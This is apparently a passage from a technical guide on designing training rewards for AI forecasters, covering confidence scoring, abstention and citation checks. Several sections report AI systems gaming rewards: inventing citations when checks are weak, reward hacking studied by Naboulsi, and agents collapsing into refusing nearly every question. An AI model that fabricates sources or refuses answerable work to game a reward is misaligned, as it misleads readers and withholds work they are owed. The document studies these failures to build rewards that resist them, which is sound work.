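In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained AI forecasters on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. A sample question made by the same method is about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. For each question, the model gave a short answer and a probability that the answer was right.

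Under a reward called the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near 0, in about 40% of samples. This resembles the collapse under the Brier score alone, but the reward here is RLCR's whole reward written another way. It gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Its expected value is s², so a genuine guess already has a higher expected reward than "Unknown".

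A name with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, only slightly more than the 0 for "Unknown". It earns about 0.10 when it is right, but 19 times in 20 it is wrong and earns −0.0025. A small group of samples may therefore contain no right answer, which makes "Unknown" look slightly better than guessing.

Chandak and colleagues added a further reward of 1 for a right answer, making the expected reward s + s². The 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much as before, and receives about 1.10 if it is correct. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On a validation set of 207 questions, accuracy rose and the Brier score stayed level. Here the extra reward strengthened a weak incentive to answer without creating a reason to misstate confidence, since it does not depend on c. For yes-or-no questions, where the model does not have to come up with its own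 answer, they kept the Brier score as the only reward.

If the designer can list the possible answers, a simpler option is to omit the confidence field and score the probabilities the model gives to all the answers after reasoning. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this with a proper score in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. On a multiple-choice exam, four small models trained this way had better Brier scores than models trained on correctness, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gao, Hu and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, though they planned this comparison only after looking at the RLCR training logs. Their method did better on the exam, and the results were mixed on checking arithmetic. For the central bank, the designer would ask for the probabilities of no change, a quarter-point cut and a larger cut, so there would be no separate confidence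 number that could be inconsistent with the forecast.

### When a reward model grades the wording

All these rewards compare the stated confidence with the outcome. A designer might instead grade the whole forecast with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score text. Such models tend to give higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on answers that were either direct or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Removing the part of each model's internal representation that tracked hedging reduced the bias considerably.

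Confidence figures affect grades in the same way as confident wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models gave higher grades to otherwise identical answers with a higher confidence figure appended. The paper traces the bias against hedging to the human raters whose preferences these models learn. The result is direct evidence of a bonus that rises with c, the stated confidence. If the grade adds 0.1c to RLCR's reward, the best confidence to state is 0.05 above s. These experiments used exam-style questions, and they don't show how quickly the bonus would rise with c for forecasts.

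*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) finds that firm wording is a poor sign that an answer is right. About 75% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Training against a reward model that penalizes hedging would probably remove even this weak signal. It is safer to score a numerical confidence field against the outcome alone, without using the reward model's grade.

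### Certainty about a probability

Suppose two forecasters both give a rate cut a probability of 0.70. One has read everything available and is certain that 0.70 is right. The other expects Thursday's inflation figures to move its forecast to 0.50 or 0.90, with equal chance. A bond trader would like to know which is which, because the second forecast may be out of date by Friday.

Rewards based on the rate decision cannot separate the two forecasters. Suppose an entry in the certainty field earns a if the bank cuts and b if it holds. The first forecaster expects to earn 0.7a + 0.3b. The second expects the same amount, because its overall probability of a cut is ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.70. Any entry that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no choice of a and b for each entry can make "certain" strictly better for the first and "uncertain" strictly better for the second.

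If a designer rewards certainty anyway, the field will measure something else. Suppose the field lets a forecaster stake up to 0.05 that its report is on the right side of 50%. Both forecasters expect to win 70% of the time, so both stake the full 0.05 and expect to gain 0.02. A forecaster reporting 0.51 would also stake the full amount. The stake then shows only that the report isn't exactly 50%, which the reader could already see.

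Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) study this problem in general. Their forecaster reports a second-order distribution, meaning a probability for each possible value of the true probability, and a loss function scores that report against one outcome. They prove impossibility results for two classes of loss. In the first, the loss is lower exactly when the reported distribution gives a higher average probability to what happened. In the second, the loss can be lower for a report that gives a lower average probability to what happened, and it must meet a further condition on how it treats the other outcomes. This second class includes some losses that push the forecaster towards spread-out distributions. The two classes do not cover every possible loss, and the paper concludes only that there "seems to be" no strictly proper second-order score.

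The argument from the two forecasters shows that no loss in these classes can be strictly proper, because any two distributions with the same average lead to the same expected loss. The theorem's further claim, that no loss in these classes can be proper at all, is too strong. The Brier score of the reported average belongs to the first class and is proper, since no report beats the honest one. But it gives the same score to every distribution with that average, so a forecaster has no reason to report its real uncertainty.

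Bengs and colleagues suggest that a meaningful score would have to compare the report with observed probabilities, which nobody has. A later forecast is a practical substitute. The designer can ask the forecaster for the average squared change it expects in its forecast by Friday. The certain forecaster would answer 0, and the one waiting for the inflation figures would answer 0.20², or 0.04. If the answer is scored by its squared difference from the squared change that actually occurs, the forecaster can expect its best score by reporting its honest average. The number is useful because, as with the hour of research, it is also the expected improvement in the Brier score from waiting for the news.

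The forecaster should not be able to control the movement it is predicting. If the designer measured changes in the forecaster's own forecasts, the forecaster could predict no movement and then ignore Thursday's figures. Using changes in a market price avoids this. The designer should measure the change from today's market price, because measuring it from the forecaster's report would give the forecaster a new reason to adjust p. The confidence field then describes the market's uncertainty, so it works best when the forecast and the market price depend on the same upcoming news.

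Forecasts of several outcomes can also reveal how confident a forecaster is in a probability, which a forecast of one outcome cannot, if the same unknown probability governs all of them. Suppose a supplier's next two deliveries are independent given its true rate of lateness. A forecaster certain that the rate is 0.70 gives two late deliveries a probability of 0.49. One who thinks 0.50 and 0.90 are equally likely also gives a single late delivery 0.70, but gives two late deliveries 0.53. An ordinary proper score on the pair can elicit this difference, though few political or economic events repeat in this way.

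### The choice to abstain

Under a Brier score, a designer can let the forecaster skip a question for a fixed loss of, say, 0.20. A forecaster with belief q expects a loss of q(1 − q) if it answers honestly. This exceeds 0.20 when q is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the forecaster will skip those questions. Our forecaster, at 0.60, would skip the rate decision. The option doesn't distort the remaining probabilities, but it removes the forecasts nearest 50% and makes the average score look better.

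For questions with a right answer, a common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains, a rational model then abstains when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 82% for a penalty of 4.5.

Training, however, can lead an agent to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from Wikipedia. The agent received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. With no reward for refusing, it got 49.3% of answers right and refused 1.7% of the time. With a refusal reward of only 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right.

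The agent was giving up an expected reward of almost 0.50 to get 0.05, so this was not a rational response to the rewards. The training method probably explains it. Zhang and colleagues, who also rewarded citations, sampled 16 attempts at each question and rescaled the outcome rewards by their spread within the group. If eight attempts are refusals and eight are wrong answers, the refusals score +1 and the wrong answers −1 after rescaling, whether the reward for refusing is 0.05 or 0.50. *KARL* (2026) identifies this mechanism and reports that groups containing only wrong answers and refusals dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Once every attempt is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

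The effect of a refusal reward depends heavily on the agent's starting point. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, it refused only 23.9% of questions even with a refusal reward of 0.20. Overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%, while accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 64.9%. They got better results by tying the refusal reward to how often the model had previously answered each question correctly, and by lowering it when the agent refused too often. With their best setting, the agent correctly answered 52.9% of all questions and 66.2% of those it attempted.

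*TIAR* (2026) also varies the abstention reward with difficulty, on the grounds that a fixed 50% threshold treats all questions alike. That may make training more stable, but the right threshold for a reader depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which need not change with the question's difficulty.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a penalty for wrong answers can cause a similar collapse. They assume that answering every question earns a negative reward on average and that the model's decisions on different questions share parameters in a restricted way. As the model abstains more, it samples fewer answers. This weakens both the signal that could teach it which questions to attempt and the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears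 to show progress. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took at most ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

Rescaling within groups also changes the threshold. If only one attempt in a group gives an answer, its rescaled reward depends on whether the answer is right but not on the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that the model then learns to answer above a threshold of 50%, even when a penalty of 4.5 should have set it at 82%.

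Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and it receives a reward for correctness plus a strictly proper score, as in RLCR. The designer applies the threshold only when the system is in use. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions. Damani and colleagues' results support this. On HotpotQA, a model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR, because such a reward trains the model only to judge which side of the threshold an answer falls on.

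A threshold applied afterwards can also be changed without retraining, so one client can see only forecasts of at least 0.80 and another those of at least 0.60. The reward must not depend on the filter, though, because a higher reward for forecasts that reach the first client would bring back the threshold bonus and its cluster of reports at 0.80.

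## Reward citations

A citation bonus pays for whatever the designer's check accepts. If the check only counts links, an invented link earns as much as the minutes of the bank's last meeting. A designer can check four things, each of which costs more than the one before:

1. the source exists;
2. it says what the forecaster claims it says;
3. it bears on the question;
4. the forecaster has not left out sources that point the other way.

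The table shows citations that might accompany a forecast of a rate cut and the cheapest check that would expose the problem.

| What the forecaster cites | Cheapest check that catches it |
|---|---|
| A speech that no committee member gave | Existence |
| A real speech about payment systems, described as a call for lower rates | Support |
| The bank's annual report, correctly cited for the number of committee members | Relevance |
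| The minutes and the inflation figures, but not the wage figures that point to a hold | Omission |

### What each check lets through

A few lines of code can test whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links cited by ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3–13% of links were invented. Citing more links did not make them more reliable. In a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11. Of these, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's. When three models could run a link checker while writing, dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model kept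 proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

A designer can also make it impossible for an agent to invent sources. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allows its agent to cite only papers that its searches have returned. The agent was given passages from scientific papers with the citation removed, and about 60% of the time it chose the paper that the author had cited. Some of its other choices may have been reasonable, but this restriction clearly doesn't ensure that the agent cites the right paper.

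*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured how often AI models cite real sources that do not support their claims. Three open-weight models produced 4,863 citations while working on unsolved medical questions, and only 0.7% pointed to no real source. Of the real sources, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one language-model judge, and 10.6% according to another. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

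A judge has to read the source beside the claim to catch this. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward based on this check for agents that write research reports. A language model marks each claim 1 if the cited passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they do not. The agent also earns credit for citations that point to passages in its records. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives support a weight of 0.6 and valid formatting 0.4, so well-formed citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4 out of 1. Its judge may also mark a statement "fully supported" when the source backs only "most information" in it, so an otherwise accurate sentence with one invented figure could still receive that mark.

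A cited source may be wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one credible-looking but false document to the material research agents were using. The agents then endorsed its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, compared with none without the document. A citation to that document would pass a support check, because the document does contain the agent's claim.

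A citation can also be accurate when the cited document had no influence on the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a document that agrees. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small model that answered questions from five passages. They copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. For a question about who played the Joker, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead of the article on Ledger. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same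 model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

A relevance check measures how much a source should change the forecast. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model examines each piece of evidence separately and estimates what it implies about the event. A formula then combines these estimates, so anyone can remove one item and recalculate the forecast.

Suppose the rate-cut forecaster starts with odds of 0.75 to 1 in favor of a cut, a probability of 0.43. The minutes multiply the odds by 1.5, the inflation figures by 2 and the wage figures by two-thirds. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.

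| Evidence removed | Forecast from the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Minutes | 0.50 |
| Inflation figures | 0.43 |
| Wage figures | 0.69 |
| Number of committee members | 0.60 |

The number of committee members makes no difference to the forecast, so citing it should earn nothing. Repeated evidence is harder to handle. If a newspaper article repeats the inflation figures and the formula treats it as new evidence, the forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If a model reads everything together, removing either the article or the figures alone may leave the forecast unchanged, so both would look irrelevant. The designer should use a separate model to estimate each citation's effect, because a forecaster rewarded for relevant citations has a reason to overstate it.

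None of these checks reveals what the forecaster left out. Omissions take the most work to check because someone has to repeat the search independently. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked commercial research agents about debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5's research mode to 95% for Copilot's. By this standard, a single weak objection is enough to make an answer count as balanced, so a forecaster could learn to add one every time.

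### When inventing a source pays

Suppose each accepted citation earns 0.05, and an invented one that the check catches earns nothing and costs 0.50. If the check catches a share d of inventions, an invented citation earns on average

0.05(1 − d) − 0.50d = 0.05 − 0.55d.

This is positive when d is below 1/11, so a forecaster gains on average by inventing citations if the designer catches fewer than about 9% of them. For a bonus b and a penalty L, the threshold for d is b/(b + L).

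The calculation compares inventing a source with citing nothing. If the forecaster could find a real source with effort worth 0.01, citing it would earn 0.04, and inventing one would be better only if d were below about 2%. The forecaster is therefore most tempted to invent sources when real ones are scarce or hard to find.

A designer can stay above the threshold by checking only a sample of citations. If a thorough check detects 80% of invented citations, checking a random 12% of citations catches 9.6% of all the invented ones. That is barely enough, so a designer who isn't sure of the 80% should check more.

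Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, but it also means a forecaster loses more when the check wrongly flags a real source. If the check wrongly flags a share f of real citations, an honest citation earns an average of 0.05 − 0.55f before counting effort, which reaches zero at the same 9%. Rao and colleagues found that websites blocked their automated requests for 7–17% of links in one of their experiments, mostly links to academic publishers. Nearly all the blocked pages they later tried in a real browser were live. If a designer treated every blocked page as an invention, an honest citation would lose 0.04 on average at the 17% rate. Jeong's first existence check similarly counted temporary errors as missing papers, and overstated invention more than tenfold.

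A safer rule is to give no reward for a source that the checker cannot open and to penalize only sources confirmed to be invented. The forecaster then has no reason to invent a paywalled article, and if it honestly cites a real one, it loses only the effort of finding it.

### Do rewards cause invented citations?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether language models invent citations in the pattern that a reward for citing would produce. Naboulsi registered the predictions before any model answered. The 900 questions were divided equally between US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Within each field, a third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

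Twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, answered the questions without retrieval. They came from three model families. Each family had a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and three post-trained versions, which had gone on to learn from example answers and then, in two of the three versions, from further stages such as training on preferences between answers. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

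- the question alone;
- a request for at least two academic citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation;
- a request for an answer of similar length to the one with citations, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi checked the citations against legal and scholarly databases, then used a language model with web search to review those that the databases could not confirm.

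When the prompt asked for citations, the share of post-trained models' answers containing at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking only for a longer answer, which has room for more citations, produced 45%, so length alone does not explain the full rise. In the base models, asking for citations reduced the share from 9% to 1%, largely because they mostly stopped citing anything.

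Naboulsi also built a preference model, a program that picks the better of two answers, to see which answers a careless judge would reward. Its only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and publications looked, so it had no information about whether the sources existed. On a model family that was not in its training data, it picked the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52%, close to chance, though nearly all of those pairs were ties.

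The study's main prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that, if models invent citations because they are rewarded for it, post-training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure works, which a model is unlikely to remember. Fabrication for these works rose from 5% in base models to 57% at the final stage, but it also rose for the other questions, and the rise for obscure works was not significantly steeper than for well-known ones.

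With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi therefore added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and repeated the analysis. The predicted pattern still did not appear, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction. Asking for citations still increased fabrication in post-trained models, from 35% to 75%. However, it also increased fabrication in one of the new checkpoints, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, from 48% to 72%, so the drop seen in the first three base models is not a general rule.

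The timing of the increase also makes reward a less likely cause. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Someone may have chosen those examples because they looked well sourced, but that would be a different mechanism from a model learning which answers earn reward.

The exact percentages, and therefore the size of the rise, are uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations, the checking process caught 78% of those that Naboulsi had labeled fabricated, and 22% of its fabrication verdicts were wrong. Nobody else labeled the sample, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed. The figure of 74% also depends on a correction for citations that the databases had wrongly confirmed. Without that correction, the percentage still rises, but from 32% to 57%.

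Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. A model that follows the instruction to cite but can't check its memory would produce much the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models. A forecaster that searches the web has less need to invent citations, although Naboulsi cites earlier work in which commercial legal tools with access to case law still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. Whatever the cause, a designer who rewards each citation without checking it would favor the models that fabricate more.

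### Rewards built to resist gaming

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward search agents for supporting each step of an answer. Their training questions require several linked facts. An invented example is "Which economist taught the bank's current governor and voted against the last rate rise?" Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent must find. The facts in this example are that X is the bank's current governor, that Y taught X, and that Y voted against the last rate rise.

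After each attempt, a judge gives credit for a fact only if it meets three conditions:

- the agent's final response names everyone and everything in the fact;
- the web pages it cites fully support the fact;
- a chain of supported facts connects it to the agent's answer.

The reward is the share of facts that meet all three conditions. Without the last condition, an agent could earn credit for a person who fits one of the facts but has nothing to do with its answer. The judge looks at no more than 20 cited links, so the agent cannot earn the reward by citing everything it finds. Zhang, Lv and colleagues add this reward, with a weight of 0.3, only when the answer is right.

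On four search benchmarks, the citation reward raised the average score by 5.1 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 30 billion, compared with the same models trained on correct answers alone. When the agents could use twice as much text as in training, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. Removing the connection condition lowered the smaller model's score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, from 17.5% to 15.1%.

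Agents trained with the citation reward also supported their answers better. On questions that all the larger agents solved, the agent trained with this reward cited 4.3 pages on average and met all three conditions for 5.2 of 10.1 facts, compared with 3.5 pages and 4.0 facts for the agent trained only on correct answers. About half the facts were still unsupported or unconnected. The judge agreed with a human on 95% of 164 facts, but these came from only ten attempts by an agent that had not yet trained against it. During training, an agent makes thousands of attempts and could find the judge's mistakes.

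This method needs a question that states the relevant facts. "Will the bank cut its rate?" states none, so the designer would have to write a list of them, such as the last vote, inflation against the bank's projection, and wage growth. The designer should fix the list before anyone sees the forecast, and can include facts that favor a hold. The same judge would then catch some omissions with little extra work.

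An agent that stays within the 20-link limit is not penalized for unnecessary citations. Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty in their study of search agents that learn to abstain. Their judge has a list of the facts needed to reach the right answer. It gives a coverage score between 0 and 1 for how many of these facts the cited documents contain, and a redundancy score of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. The redundancy score is meant to stop the agent from citing every document it retrieves.

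After the rescaling within groups described earlier, coverage has a weight of 3, the score for the answer or abstention has a weight of 2, and redundancy has a weight of −1. Citing everything therefore still increases the total reward if the rise in the rescaled coverage score is more than a third of the rise in the rescaled redundancy score. The main comparisons concern abstention, so they do not measure how many unnecessary citations the penalty prevents.

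A redundancy penalty could also discourage forecasters from citing contrary evidence. If the judge treats any source that does not support the reported probability as irrelevant, it will count the wage figures as padding, and the forecaster will learn to leave them out. The designer should tell the judge to penalize only sources that have no bearing on the forecasting question.

### True but one-sided citations

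In the rate-cut example, the minutes and the inflation figures are real and relevant to the decision, and the forecaster describes them accurately. If the forecaster also weighed the wage figures without citing them, its report of 0.60 is honest, but its citations are misleading. A reader who starts from 0.43 and considers only the two cited sources will arrive at 0.69.

A bonus for supporting citations can also shift the reported probability, because it gives the forecaster a reason to search for supporting material, and what the forecaster reads affects what it believes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a small forecasting model was right on 86–94% of questions when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when it did not. Part of that gap may be because the questions with helpful news were easier. Still, a model that relies this heavily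 on retrieved text is likely to be swayed by a one-sided search.

If the forecaster never reads the wage figures, it may both believe and report 0.69. The report matches the belief, so it isn't distorted in the sense used so far, and a proper scoring rule has worked as intended, but the citation bonus has made the belief itself less accurate.

The Brier score provides some incentive to look for contrary evidence, because reporting 0.69 when the full evidence supports 0.60 worsens the expected score by about 0.009. But in the earlier example, finding two sources for a hold took effort equivalent to 0.025, or about 0.0125 per source. If finding the wage figures takes as much effort as finding one of those sources, looking for them isn't worthwhile unless the designer rewards it.

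Stricter checks that cited sources exist and support the claims made can increase a forecaster's incentive to misreport its probability. A forecaster that can invent sources freely can support any report with equal ease, so V(p), the largest extra reward available at each report, is flat. Once the designer rules out invention, the forecaster has to find real sources, which are scarcer for a hold. The earlier jump in V at 0.50 then returns and distorts the reported probability.

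One remedy is to reward the forecaster for citing one source on each side, whatever probability it reports. With the earlier figures, one source for a cut and one for a hold together take effort worth 0.015, so the bonus of 0.03 is worth a net 0.015 at every report and V is flat again. The forecaster also reads at least one piece of contrary evidence before it settles on a number. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment for forecasting agents, includes a similar instruction in its prompt to lay out the main reasons for and against each outcome and ask what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong. An instruction is easier to add than a bonus, but the forecaster may learn to ignore it during training if following it earns no reward.

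Some questions have no serious source on one side, and a strict requirement to cite both sides would push the forecaster to invent a source or exaggerate a weak one. The designer can instead accept a record of a search that found nothing. Someone should repeat a sample of those searches, because a forecaster can easily find nothing by wording a query badly.

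## Decide whether explanation quality deserves a reward

A designer might reward good explanations to improve accuracy, since citations don't show how well a forecaster reasoned from what it read. Among human forecasters, better explanations tend to accompany more accurate forecasts. But in a ten-month experiment, people held accountable only for their reasoning forecast less accurately than people held accountable for their results.

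### Do good explanations accompany accurate forecasts?

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analyzed 55,463 forecasts that people had explained in writing during a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They listed 60 reasoning patterns, such as using statistics on past events, oversimplifying, and considering how much time is left. GPT-4o marked each explanation 0, 1 or 2 for each pattern, and a regression combined these marks into a single score. The researchers then tested how well the score predicted accuracy on data they had held back from the regression.

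The correlation between explanation score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts, so the score explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy. For a forecaster's average over a season, the correlation was 0.51, or about 26% of the variation. Averages show a stronger relationship because luck evens out over many questions. The weaker correlation is still useful, because in tests from one season to the next, the explanation score predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's past record did (0.16 against 0.13). The past record was better at predicting accuracy over a whole season (0.70 against 0.55).

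The explanation score is much more useful for spotting weak forecasts than for ranking good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation score and compared their Brier scores with those of other recent forecasts on the same questions. The lowest group was 0.13 worse than those other forecasts, and the third-lowest was only 0.04 worse. Brier scores then improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is better than average.

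The score also gives little support for rewarding an explanation just for stating a mechanism. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations and had a small negative weight in the regression after accounting for the other patterns. For single forecasts, the largest positive weight was for explanations that matched the stated probability, and the largest negative weight was for extreme confidence.

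The evidence for AI forecasters is thinner. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast events that had already happened, using only articles from before a simulated date. Some agents also drew a graph of the causes they expected to matter. These agents identified more of the key events and used more relevant sources when their forecasts were correct. However, the researchers took their list of key events from an analysis made after the outcome, so an agent that expected the opposite result would naturally name fewer of them. Drawing the graph did not improve accuracy. Agents that searched and drew a graph were right 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for agents that only searched.

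In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language-model judge found no difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at extracting evidence, but rated GPT-5 much higher at combining it. GPT-5 also made better predictions. A stronger model may be better at both combining evidence and predicting, so this comparison between models does not show that improving a model's explanations would improve its forecasts.

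### Human raters reward length

If a designer rewards explanations that people rate highly, the forecaster will probably write longer ones. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for applying the methods taught in training, without seeing the probabilities. Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the explanation score.

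The ratings correlated much more strongly with length (0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. Raters favored many of the right patterns, such as concrete facts, but gave them the wrong weights. In particular, they hardly penalized extreme confidence.

Human ratings did better in a second dataset, which contained 42,809 explanations of forecasts about events in 2025. Raters judged how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the explanation score did for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but still worse for forecasters' averages (0.33 against 0.46). Length was the strongest single predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. So human ratings can contain information about accuracy, but a forecaster can raise them by adding text.

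### What happened when people answered for their reasoning

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,850 people in the same tournament. Everyone took a 90-minute course in forecasting methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning process, or both equally. Participants could forecast up to 137 questions over ten months.

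Half of the process score came from ratings of explanations by forecasters outside the experiment. The other half came from behavior that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years:

- how often people forecast each question;
- how many links they put in their explanations;
- how many news links they clicked on;
- how many explanations they submitted as especially useful.

Participants knew roughly how the score worked but not which behaviors it counted.

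The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast. Chang and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.149 |
| Process | 0.165 |

On a separate platform, a group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.206, while people held accountable for accuracy scored 0.141. The researchers recruited these people separately and caution that the unaccountable group was not well matched and had no training. The comparison among the three randomly assigned groups is more reliable.

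The differences between individuals were smaller than those between group averages. People held accountable for process had Brier scores about 0.009 worse than people held accountable for accuracy. This difference was only just statistically significant and disappeared under another measure of error. People held accountable for both did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

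The process and accuracy groups performed about equally well on early questions, and the gap opened later. Chang and colleagues suggest that standard methods protect people from common mistakes but also give them a safe routine to follow, while people judged on results are freer to experiment and find out what works. Feedback may also explain part of the gap. The accuracy group received Brier scores about three times a month as questions resolved. The process group learned the outcomes but did not get a detailed breakdown of its Brier scores until the season ended.

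Holding forecasters accountable for their process did help other people. Outside forecasters changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the group that answered for both process and accuracy and 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation.

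The group held accountable for both outcome and process is the closest comparison for a designer who wants to add a bonus to a Brier score. It kept most of the benefit to readers and lost little accuracy, if any. But this is only one experiment, and *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) describes research on the question as scant and inconclusive. An AI forecaster in training may also exploit a process score more than these people did, because it can discover by trial and error which behaviors earn points.

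### Why a good predictor can be a bad incentive

In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use and report those methods, yet it was the least accurate. A marker such as reported method use can predict accuracy because careful forecasters happen to produce it, but rewarding it gives careless forecasters a reason to produce it too.

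Suppose 100 forecasters answer the rate-cut question. Thorough research would improve each one's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, a gain of 0.04. The effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.02 for half of them, so they do the research, and 0.06 for the rest, so they don't.

The marker is a sentence saying how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions. With no bonus, 40 of the 50 forecasters who did the research include it, and so do 10 of the 50 who didn't.

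The designer now adds a bonus of 0.03 for the sentence. Forecasters who have done the research can write it without extra effort. The others can make up a plausible figure with effort worth 0.005, for a net gain of 0.025. Doing the research would bring them only 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.01, so they make up the figure.

| Stage | Forecasts with the sentence | Share of these backed by research | Expected Brier score with the sentence | Expected Brier score without it |
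|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50 | 80% | 0.208 | 0.232 |
| Half of the careless forecasters have adapted | 75 | 67% | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| Everyone has adapted | 100 | 50% | 0.220 | – |

The average score of all 100 forecasts stays at 0.22 throughout. The designer gives the bonus to every forecast, gets no extra accuracy and loses a useful warning sign. The middle row could easily mislead an auditor into thinking the bonus works, because the gap between forecasts with and without the sentence has grown from 0.024 to 0.027. It has grown because only careless forecasters still leave the sentence out.

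The same bonus would work if the figure were harder to fake. Suppose the designer checks it against the bank's records, so that a convincing fake takes effort worth 0.025. Faking then brings a net gain of 0.005 and research brings 0.01, so everyone does the research, and the average Brier score improves to 0.20. When faking brings a net gain, the bonus strengthens the incentive to do research only by the effort of faking the figure, which research makes unnecessary. That effort is 0.005 without the check and 0.025 with it. This may help explain why the citation reward designed by Zhang, Lv and colleagues, which was similarly hard to fake, improved accuracy.

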